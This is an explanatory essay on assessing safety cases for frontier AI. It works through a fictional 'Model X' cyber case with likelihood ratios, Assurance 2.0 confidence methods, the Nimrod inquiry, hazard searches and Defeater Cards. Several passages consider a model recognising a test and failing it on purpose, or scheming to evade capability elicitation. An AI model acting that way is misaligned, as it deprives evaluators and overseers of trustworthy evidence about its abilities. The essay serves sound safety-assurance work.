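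Strict rules might also drive companies away from conferences that apply them. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a claim too secret to show even to a confidential panel should carry less weight. The first point is weaker than the second, because companies already publish many of their safety claims in their own reports, without peer review.

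A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, because two laboratories could get identical scores from the same badly chosen tasks. Disclosure makes such errors easier to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could criticise the comparison between 392 tries and one try because they knew how many tries each method had received. Similarly, o3's improvement over o1 in virology showed only when the test's makers ran both models in the harder format.

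A rerun would have missed that improvement because it would have used the easier format again. A rerun would be just as unhelpful if Model X recognised the 300 tasks as a test and failed them on purpose, because an outside firm using the same tasks would probably also record zero. The firm would have a better chance of discovering the problem with new tasks that look like ordinary customer work.

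## How strongly the evidence supports the claim

If an outside firm repeats the Model X test and also records zero, it has confirmed the score. The firm still has to decide how strongly that score supports the claim that Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Probability theory offers a way to calculate this, but someone has to supply the numbers.

### Likelihood ratios

Evidence supports a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Write *C* for the claim, *E* for the evidence and P(*E* | *C*) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

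P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)

Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is useless because it was equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reviewer updates the odds after a test by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio.

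Suppose a reviewer thinks, before the test, that the claim about Model X is as likely to be true as false. The reviewer estimates that a model unable to carry out a serious attack would score zero with a probability of 0.9, since it might still solve an easy task, and that a model able to carry one out would score zero with a probability of 0.3. The ratio of the two estimates is 3, so a score of zero changes even odds to 3 to 1 and raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. Then the reviewer learns that the engineers made little effort to draw out the model's ability. A dangerous model now seems more likely to have scored zero, so the reviewer raises the second estimate to 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.5 and confidence to 60%.

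These inputs are only illustrative, but in this example the reviewer's confidence depends more on how likely a dangerous model is to score zero than on how likely a harmless one is. If the reviewer became certain that a harmless model would score zero, confidence would rise from 75% to only 77%. If a better test cut the chance of a dangerous model scoring zero to 0.03, confidence would rise to 97%.

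Statisticians often use the logarithm of the ratio so they can add up the scores for independent pieces of evidence. In base 10, a ratio of 3 scores about 0.48, a ratio of 1.5 scores about 0.18, and useless evidence, which has a ratio of 1, scores zero.

If Model X also scored zero on another team's tasks, and that test were independent and equally strong, the odds would reach 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But a model that deliberately failed the first test would probably fail the second as well. Suppose that, after scoring zero once, a dangerous model has a 0.8 probability of doing so again and a harmless model has a 0.9 probability. The second test then has a ratio of only about 1.1, which raises confidence from 75% to 77%.

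The likelihood ratio is one of several "confirmation measures". *Comments and Criticism* (2000), a note in the *Journal of Philosophy*, also lists the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence, and the logarithm of one divided by the other. The table applies these ideas to three reviewers who agree about the Model X test (0.9 and 0.3) but start with different opinions of the model:

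| Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference | After ÷ before | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 1.07 | 3 |

Only the likelihood ratio is the same for all three reviewers, so people who disagree about a model can still use it to discuss the test. The last reviewer ends up at 96% mainly because they started at 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the final probability to express confidence in the claim, once they have accepted the evidence as strong enough, rather than to measure the weight of the evidence.

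Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which confidence in a claim is much higher than the strength of the test evidence would suggest. A correct program passes its tests with a probability of about 98.5%, and a faulty one passes with a probability of 33%. The likelihood ratio is about 3, as with Model X. Yet confidence that the program is correct is 99.5% after the tests, because it was about 98.5% before them. If the engineers first check that the program's specification is easy to test against, a faulty program passes only 13% of the time, which more than doubles the ratio but barely changes the confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", but the example shows that a developer can report very high confidence after a rather weak test, and this doesn't depend on the exact values.

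### What zero successes in 300 tasks proves

Statistics can replace some of this judgement if the 300 tasks are a random sample of what attackers would ask Model X to do. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a randomly chosen task. The probability that it solves none of 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true success rate were any higher, a score of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives almost the same answer.)

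An attacker can keep trying, so a success rate below 1% does not amount to inability. The bound also holds only if the tasks are independent random draws from real use, but the developer chose them, and none involves deceiving an employee. Many of them probably resemble one another too. If the 300 tasks came in 30 groups, and a model that failed one task in a group always failed the rest, the test would give only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be almost 10%. The developer also cannot count all 1,500 attempts as independent to get a bound of 0.2%, because the five attempts at each task share whatever makes that task hard.

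Engineers of dangerous systems ask for much lower risks. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure should be so rare that it is "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type" (quoted in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate how much testing it would take to support a target of one failure per billion flight hours by testing alone. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction is a 50% chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. Engineers would therefore have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need more than a century.

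The figures for Model X and for aircraft are not directly comparable, because one is per task and the other is per flight hour. But the developer could not lower the bound from one in a hundred to one in a billion by adding tasks, since it would need about 3,000 tasks just to reach one in a thousand.

Regulators can certify aircraft sooner because engineers know much more about them than test results show. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its systems met their safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements. Aircraft engineers have good grounds for high starting odds before the final tests begin. The developer of Model X knows far less about how the model works, so its starting odds are largely a matter of opinion.

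### How doubts add up

Suppose the safety case for Model X depends on five claims. The tasks must cover the necessary skills, the test must have revealed them, the logs must be accurate, customers must get the tested version, and a year of better prompts must not close the gap. A reviewer is 95% confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

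If the reviewer doesn't know how the claims depend on one another, the answer could be from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are always true or false together, because a single doubt of 5% covers them all. It is 75% if no two claims are ever false at the same time, because the five doubts add up to 25%. In Assurance 2.0, this worst-case calculation is the "sum of doubts". For 20 claims at 95%, multiplication gives 36% and the sum of doubts gives zero.

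Under both calculations, each additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A developer who spells out 20 assumptions may therefore report less confidence than a competitor who leaves most of them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both calculations for Assurance 2.0, but they stopped recommending them for general use in December 2025. They now choose a formula according to how the claims are related. The table, which uses their figures, shows the effect on three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

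| How the claims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using the confidence in each claim if the earlier ones are true (here 89% and 95%) | 76% |
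| Each covers a separate, equal share of the danger | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, but their support overlaps completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The last row shows why engineers value different kinds of evidence. If a test and a separate guard program each gave good reason to think that Model X could do no harm, the conclusion would fail only if both did. But a developer who wrongly treats overlapping support as independent would report 99.7% instead of 90%, understating the doubt by a factor of more than 30. A reviewer who sees only the three starting figures cannot tell which row applies.

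### A trial on a cyber safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox, Krook and three colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The template's inability argument covers both known and new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the part about new attacks relies on catching them after release. Barrett and colleagues fill in this part with hypothetical details. The company needs at most seven days to deal with a new kind of AI-enabled attack: up to one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline.

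This small fragment has seven elements that need a probability: the three claims about detection, revision and shutdown, a side-claim for each, and another for the step that joins them. The researchers assigned them illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these values gave an overall confidence of 17%, while summing the doubts gave an overall confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, every element would need a confidence of about 99.3%. A complete safety case would have many more elements, so each would need even higher confidence.

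The researchers also looked for a repeatable way to obtain such probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Because they had no human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a futurist. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates came close together.

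As a check, Barrett, Fox and colleagues gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and it covers only the questions they selected.

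Next, the panel estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber template was to prove justified. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times. For seven of the doubts, the average estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down (67%) and that serious attacks may stay secret (69%). The panel gave 19% to the eighth doubt, that a model might scheme to get around the training meant to reveal its abilities. The estimates were stable across the ten runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

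The procedure was therefore reproducible, but stable estimates are a weak sign of accuracy here. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their average can be steady and wrong. The final average also gave more weight to panellists whose estimates changed least between rounds, whether or not they were right. Success on general forecasting questions may not carry over to questions about an AI company's conduct. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models. A newer panel might forecast better, but its members would still not be independent if they were copies of one model.

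Barrett, Fox and colleagues concluded that a numerical confidence level was hard to justify. Small doubts accumulate quickly, and experts often have to guess about the future because no relevant data exist. The claims are not fully independent, since the same budget and staff may serve detection, revision and shutdown. To accept the risk that monitoring will miss a new attack, a developer has to estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, which is difficult when nobody can describe the attack. Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold for the weight of evidence or for overall confidence.

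They still found the numbers useful for comparisons. In their example, settling the doubt about whether monitoring would notice an attack raised confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether the company would follow its shutdown procedure raised it only to 20%. A team with little time could therefore investigate monitoring first, although the order might change with different inputs.

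Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example with their new method. They decided multiplication was correct here because each of the three stages depends on the success of the one before. Their answer was 22%, since they left out the side-claim for the joining step. The low result therefore came mostly from the assumed inputs rather than from the formula.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

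In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The inventors seldom tested their methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases, and usually presented one example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and showed that the same formulas could also give implausible answers.

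In one type of counterexample, 19 claims are strong and one is very weak. Under a formula similar to averaging, the weak claim barely affects the result. For instance, if 19 claims had a confidence of 99% and the last had 1%, the average would still be 94%. Another counterexample changes only how finely the writer divides the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the writer splits the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

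For one safety argument based on a list of hazards, a method gave about 89.5% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list's completeness was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, meaning that the engineers were almost certain they had missed a hazard, the method still gave 86.4% confidence that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these results because reviewers calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, so they would already have rejected a claim with a confidence of 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because a sensible writer would not divide an argument arbitrarily, and dividing it would change the confidence in each part. In the hazard example, their formula multiplies by confidence in the list, so doubts about the list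 sharply lower the result.

This reply deals with the extreme cases better than the moderate ones. A claim that a reviewer accepts with 70% confidence could pass the check for soundness and then have its low confidence hidden by an average. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method can also give an odd answer. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are different and independent enough, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, although a second favourable analysis should not reduce confidence. They support the method with derivations and worked examples, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for experiments or historical studies still applies.

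Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The one supporter had used networks of conditional probabilities and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

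Words can mislead as well as numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

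The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, as in a likelihood ratio, but reported the answers as grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that they left out numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, many pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who did this assessment found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that its results were not directly useful.

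Grades avoid false precision, but two reviewers can both write "moderate" and mean different things. One remedy is to report a range along with the grade. If the Model X reviewer is unsure whether a dangerous model would score zero with a probability of 0.3 or 0.6, they could call the support weak and add that the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 3. Readers could then see how strong the reviewer thinks the evidence is and which estimate is uncertain.

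Another option is to count how many doubts, or defeaters, have been resolved. A writer who resolves eight of ten reports "8 out of 10", which is not a probability. Diemert, Shortt and Weber note that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A developer could report the same score after resolving eight trivial doubts and leaving two serious ones.

### What to ask about a confidence figure

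Suppose the developer of Model X announces 95% confidence in its safety case. A reader should find out what the percentage refers to, because confidence in an argument is different from the risk of an attack. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects them:

overall risk = (confidence × risk if the argument is right) + (doubt × risk if the argument is wrong)

Suppose the yearly risk of a serious attack is one in a million if the developer's argument is right and one in a hundred if it is wrong. If the developer is 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. The developer should therefore state both how confident it is and what could happen if the argument is wrong.

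The reader should also ask who supplied the probabilities, on what grounds, and whether they did so before seeing the test result. Another group working from the same evidence should arrive at similar figures without seeing the first group's answers. The developer should also state how probable it thought the claim was before the test, since a final figure of 95% may mostly reflect that earlier opinion.

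A reader needs to know which claims the developer treated as independent when calculating overall confidence, and how the result changes if they are not. The developer can show this by repeating the calculation with the least favourable inputs it still considers plausible. If confidence falls from 95% to 60%, the lower figure matters more for the decision. The developer should also name the weakest claim the argument depends on, because confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed confidence in that claim.

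A percentage is useful for a decision only if somebody has said how much confidence the decision requires, preferably before the calculation. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that 95% may be far too low for a system that could cause a disaster. The percentage also doesn't account for doubts that nobody has identified.

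## Whether anything has been left out

To find omissions, reviewers must work out what a safety case should contain and compare that with what it contains. A computer program can make part of this comparison, but the rest requires people who know the system and its surroundings.

### Four kinds of completeness

A safety case can overlook a hazard, make a claim without support, ignore a known doubt, or cover only part of the system's life.

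| What should be complete | What a program can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the case deals with every relevant source of harm | Each hazard on the developer's list has a claim about it | Whether the list is complete |
| Support: every claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims | No branch of the argument ends without evidence | Whether the evidence is good and each step follows |
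| Doubts: every known defeater has an answer | No recorded doubt is still open | Whether the answers are right, and whether staff reported every doubt they had |
| Lifetime: the case covers the system from development to retirement | Each stage has an entry, and no expiry date has passed | Whether anything has changed that matters for safety |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) begins a safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the argument supports it by addressing each entry in the hazard log, the developer's running list of hazards. The log contains three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A program could confirm that each entry has its own claim. If the pump's battery could also overheat and burn the patient, the program would still find no gap, because the log doesn't mention the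 battery. A developer can also make a case look more complete by listing fewer hazards.

Hawkins also recommends separating the risk argument, which contains only claims about what causes or prevents harm, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust those claims. In the Model X case, the claim that the model can't solve the tasks belongs in the risk argument, and a claim that the engineers who read the logs were competent belongs in the confidence argument. When writers mix the two, the case grows long, and a reader can easily miss that nothing controls a particular hazard.

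### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed serious design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years and a safety case that should have caught them. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary.

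The aerospace company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

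The duct fire was therefore on the list, but people mishandled the entry. After the first two phases, a program could have counted the open hazards and raised an alarm. Once the ministry's team had rated the fire tolerable, that count would have fallen even though the aircraft was as dangerous as before. The inquiry found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems later apologised and acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

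The Nimrod safety case had more serious omissions than unfinished entries. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said it did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Military safety cases in general described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear and age, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Haddon-Cave also cited an earlier rail inquiry, in which a former inspector of railways said auditors checked whether a company was following its safety case but seldom asked whether the case was adequate.

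Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended shorter documents, written inside the organisation with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. AI developers already write their own cases, but the people who test a model may not be the ones who see how customers use it. Before treating its hazard list as finished, the developer of Model X could ask its support and security staff what they have seen go wrong.

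### Leveson's criticism and the reply

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who often uses the Nimrod as an example, doubts that safety cases are a good way to certify dangerous systems. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore the rest. As a result, a safety case can omit hazards that nobody looked for even if every sentence in it is true.

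Leveson also objects that companies write safety cases after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much, and that the work becomes a paper exercise. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

Some supporters of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

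In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that a strong regulator is the remedy. He helped to develop the British safety case rules for offshore oil and gas, and later the body that enforces such rules in Australia. In both countries, the regulator rigorously challenges each case, and Wilkinson complains that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He adds that fixed rules don't prove safety either.

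The two also disagree about results. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and said that North Sea data did not support it. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules, so they can't show what the rules changed. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that the rules improved hazard identification. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Leveson and Wilkinson both accept that it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else that changed, and major accidents are too rare to provide much data.

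Wilkinson's reply is of limited help to a company that writes a safety case voluntarily, because no regulator has to approve the case. Hawkins proposes a remedy that the company can apply itself. The writer develops one level of the argument, then looks for reasons why each new claim might be false before developing the next level. Checking at each level should catch a bad assumption before the writer builds many other claims on it. An independent review follows, and later changes to the system lead to an update. Hawkins illustrates the method only with the simplified insulin pump, so nobody yet knows how much bias it removes. The method also depends on how well people search for hazards and then for weak points in the argument.

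### Searching for missing hazards

A search for hazards starts with a description of the system and its setting. For Model X, the description would include the model, its tools, the customers, the people who might misuse it, the computers it could reach and the staff who watch for trouble. Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model does not cause harm on its own. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone wants one and can get the materials. A description that covers only the software therefore leaves out part of every hazard.

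The developer's engineers then trace paths to harm in both directions. They work backwards from a harm, such as a shutdown of a hospital's computers, and ask whether an intruder could have got in through a software weakness, a stolen password, a deceived employee or a supplier's account. They also work forwards from each part of the system and ask what harm could follow. For example, a customer might give Model X access to a password manager so that it can book travel, which would also give the model access to the customer's other accounts.

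Engineers can draw these paths as a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a diagram for a driverless car, low sun makes the camera less reliable, so the car notices a pedestrian later. Rain increases the car's stopping distance. Either problem alone might be harmless, but together they could kill someone. A list with separate entries for low sun and rain could miss the combination. Once engineers have data, they can also attach probabilities to the arrows and estimate how often the combination occurs.

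A causal model still leaves uncertainty because the diagram may lack a cause, the probabilities may be wrong, and the AI may react to a strange scene in a way nobody predicted. Engineers therefore also monitor the car on the road. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems and suggest extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that combining these extensions may partly close the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. The gap is probably wider for Model X, because attackers change their methods when a defence works, whereas glare depends on the position of the sun, which anyone can calculate.

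A comparison with an independent list can reveal how much a search has missed. Suppose the developer of Model X lists 20 hazards. An outside team that hasn't seen the list finds 15, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The outsiders found 12 of the developer's 20 hazards, or 60%. If they found the same share of all hazards, their 15 are 60% of the total, which is therefore

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25.

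Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true here. If both teams had read the same papers on AI and cyberattacks, they would find the same familiar hazards and miss the same obscure ones. The overlap would then be large and the estimate of missing hazards too low. The figure is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the two lists had only four hazards in common, the estimated total would be 75, and the developer would know that it had much more searching to do.

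### A list of prompts

Another source of independent ideas is a published list of things that writers tend to forget. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, was first published in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case should address and pitfalls that other developers have run into. Developers must cover some topics in every safety case and can omit others if they state a reason. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for dealing with each topic or set a pass mark for the product's safety.

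Frontier AI could have a similar list. These five entries illustrate the format:

| Topic | Pitfall |
|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Starting the safety case at public release, although staff have used the model for months |
| Theft | Assuming that the company's safeguards still apply after someone steals a copy of the model |
| Combined use | Testing one copy of the model when a customer could run 1,000 copies together or add a rival's model |
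| Access | Checking which tools come with the model but not which accounts customers will connect to it |
| Shutdown | Planning to withdraw the model without checking whether hospitals or power companies will depend on it by then |

Such a list would not require experts to agree on how to test a model, the question that divides them most. Reviewers could also use it straight away, since they can easily see whether a document covers theft. A list for a general-purpose model is harder to write than one for a driverless car, because the car has one job and the model may have thousands. The list would also go out of date as models gained abilities. Developers might answer every item and then stop thinking, which would bring back the paper exercise that Leveson and Haddon-Cave criticise. To reduce this risk, the body that keeps the list could revise it after each serious incident and require developers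 to add hazards specific to their models.

### What to do with a doubt

An argument can list every hazard and still contain other mistakes, such as a faulty test or a step that doesn't follow. Reviewers record doubts about such mistakes as defeaters. The developer can answer each doubt with evidence, change the system to remove the problem, narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies, or accept the remaining risk and justify doing so. A doubt with none of these responses is still open, like H73 on the Nimrod list.

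The record has to be specific enough for someone to act on. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers on defeaters and related kinds of documentation and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. For instance, it should state who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it applies to, why someone dismissed it, and what would reopen it.

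A Defeater Card is a form that records this information under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The researchers filled in one card for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more for systems in various fields. The drone's safety case claims that its sensors reliably detect nearby hazards in the air. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the drone then switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some drones can't use it.

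With all this on one form, a reviewer can see that the remedy is too narrow. The card names radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes, but the remedy, a camera that avoids the sun, does nothing about clutter. The card for the DNA circuit has the status "Mitigated" yet lists several remaining risks, including sensitivity to temperature. Reporting only the number of mitigated defeaters would hide these risks.

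Gohar and colleagues tested the cards only on their own examples, not in a study with other engineers or reviewers, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help people find more errors or make better decisions. The cards also take time to fill in. The researchers warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and omits the serious ones to make the case look robust. They suggest that outside assessors could help, and so could software that extracts possible defeaters from logs and records of past failures.

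### Three defeaters for Model X

The table applies a shortened card to three doubts about Model X. The details are fictional, like the rest of the case.

| Question | Crashed attempts | Deceived employees | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The side-claim that the test would have revealed an ability to solve the tasks | The side-claim that any dangerous model can solve at least one task | The top claim, for the later months of the year it covers |
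| Why? | About 50 of the 1,500 attempts may have crashed and counted as failures | An attacker can talk an employee into giving up a password, and no task tests this | Customers may find prompts or tools that make the model more capable |
| Who raised it? | Engineers who read 60 logs | An outside security expert | A reviewer who had studied earlier models |
| When does it apply? | During the test | From the day of release | At any time after release |
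| How does the developer respond? | It answers the doubt with evidence | It narrows the claim | It accepts the remaining risk |

The engineers search all 1,500 logs for crashed attempts. Suppose they find 48 and repeat them, and Model X fails every time. This resolves the doubt about the crashes, apart from the small chance that the search missed one. If Model X solved a task in even one of the repeated attempts, the developer could no longer claim that it solved none, and the argument would fail.

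The developer has no tasks that involve deception, so it narrows the top claim to "Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own without deceiving a person." The argument is now easier to defend, but the model is just as dangerous. Whoever decides on the release still has to know whether Model X could trick a hospital clerk. The narrower claim doesn't cover that hazard, so the developer needs a separate argument about deception, perhaps based on new tests or on a block that stops the model from contacting strangers.

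No test before release can rule out later improvements by customers. The developer therefore accepts some risk and promises to repeat the test every month with the best prompts and tools known at the time. To justify this, it must estimate how much harm could occur in the weeks between an improvement and the next test, and explain why testing more often would not be worthwhile. It should also name the person who accepts the risk and state which test result would make them withdraw the model. The ministry's team also accepted a risk when it rated the Nimrod's fire hazard "Tolerable", but on grounds that the inquiry called inadequate and unrealistic.

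### When the search for doubts may stop

Reviewers could raise doubts forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Assurance 2.0 lets them stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, calls an argument that meets this standard "indefeasible". Its writers have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that there is "no new information that could change our assessment".

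The rule lets reviewers drop doubts that couldn't change the decision. Suppose someone suspects that the score sheet for Model X labels a network task as an encryption task. The model failed the task either way, so nobody has to settle the question before the release. But if someone suspects that the engineers left the refusal safeguards on during the test, the reviewers have to investigate, because the answer could change the decision.

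One objection is that reviewers who know the same facts can disagree about which doubts are "credible". For example, because AISI had seen no model spontaneously fail tasks on purpose by the end of 2025, one reviewer may dismiss the possibility that Model X did so. Another may call it credible because some models could do it when testers told them to. The rule doesn't settle which of them is right. The people who considered the Nimrod "safe anyway" would also have said that no credible doubt remained.

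Another difficulty with Rushby's wording is that it refers to information nobody has yet. Engineers can come close to meeting this standard when they understand a system almost completely and have designed it to be easy to analyse. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Claiming that no new information could change the assessment of a frontier AI system would mean predicting the results of future research, which is risky in a field where new attacks appear every month.

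A regulator or company could still make the judgement less arbitrary by defining "credible" before the review starts. If a doubt counts as credible only when the same failure has happened before, reviewers will finish quickly but ignore every new danger. If it counts whenever one qualified outsider can describe step by step how the failure could occur, reviewers will catch more dangers but also spend time on remote possibilities. The more harm a system could do, the stronger the reasons for the second definition. Under either definition, reviewers should record each doubt they dismiss and why, so that later reviewers can reopen it.

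The stopping rule could also depend on who has searched and what they found. If three outside experts each spend a week on the Model X case and the last one finds two new doubts that could change the decision, it is too early to stop. If the last one finds none, that is modest evidence that few remain, provided the experts differ in background and had access to the records.

### Expiry dates and triggers for revision

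A search that was thorough in January may be out of date by June. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat on shelves and were no use for keeping track of hazards. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point in asking for frontier AI safety cases that cover a system's whole life.

A safety case can become wrong even if the system does not change. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) warns that a safety case from the design stage may fall short once people use the system, often because the designers misjudged how people and automation would work together. For example, customers might at first read every command that Model X proposes and then, after months without trouble, approve them all unread. Any argument that relies on human approval would then fail.

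The developer therefore needs triggers, which are events that require it to reopen the case, and an expiry date in case it fails to notice an event. Suitable triggers for Model X might be:

| Trigger | Part of the case in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | All test results | Repeat the tests on the new version |
| Customers get a new tool, such as email | Hazard list and choice of tasks | Search for new paths to harm and add tasks |
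| A power company starts to use the model | Scope and hazard list | Write an additional argument for that setting |
| Researchers publish a better way to prompt models | Side-claim about the test | Repeat the tests with the new prompts |
| Criminals use a new kind of attack | Side-claim about the tasks | Add the attack, or exclude it from the claim and deal with it separately |
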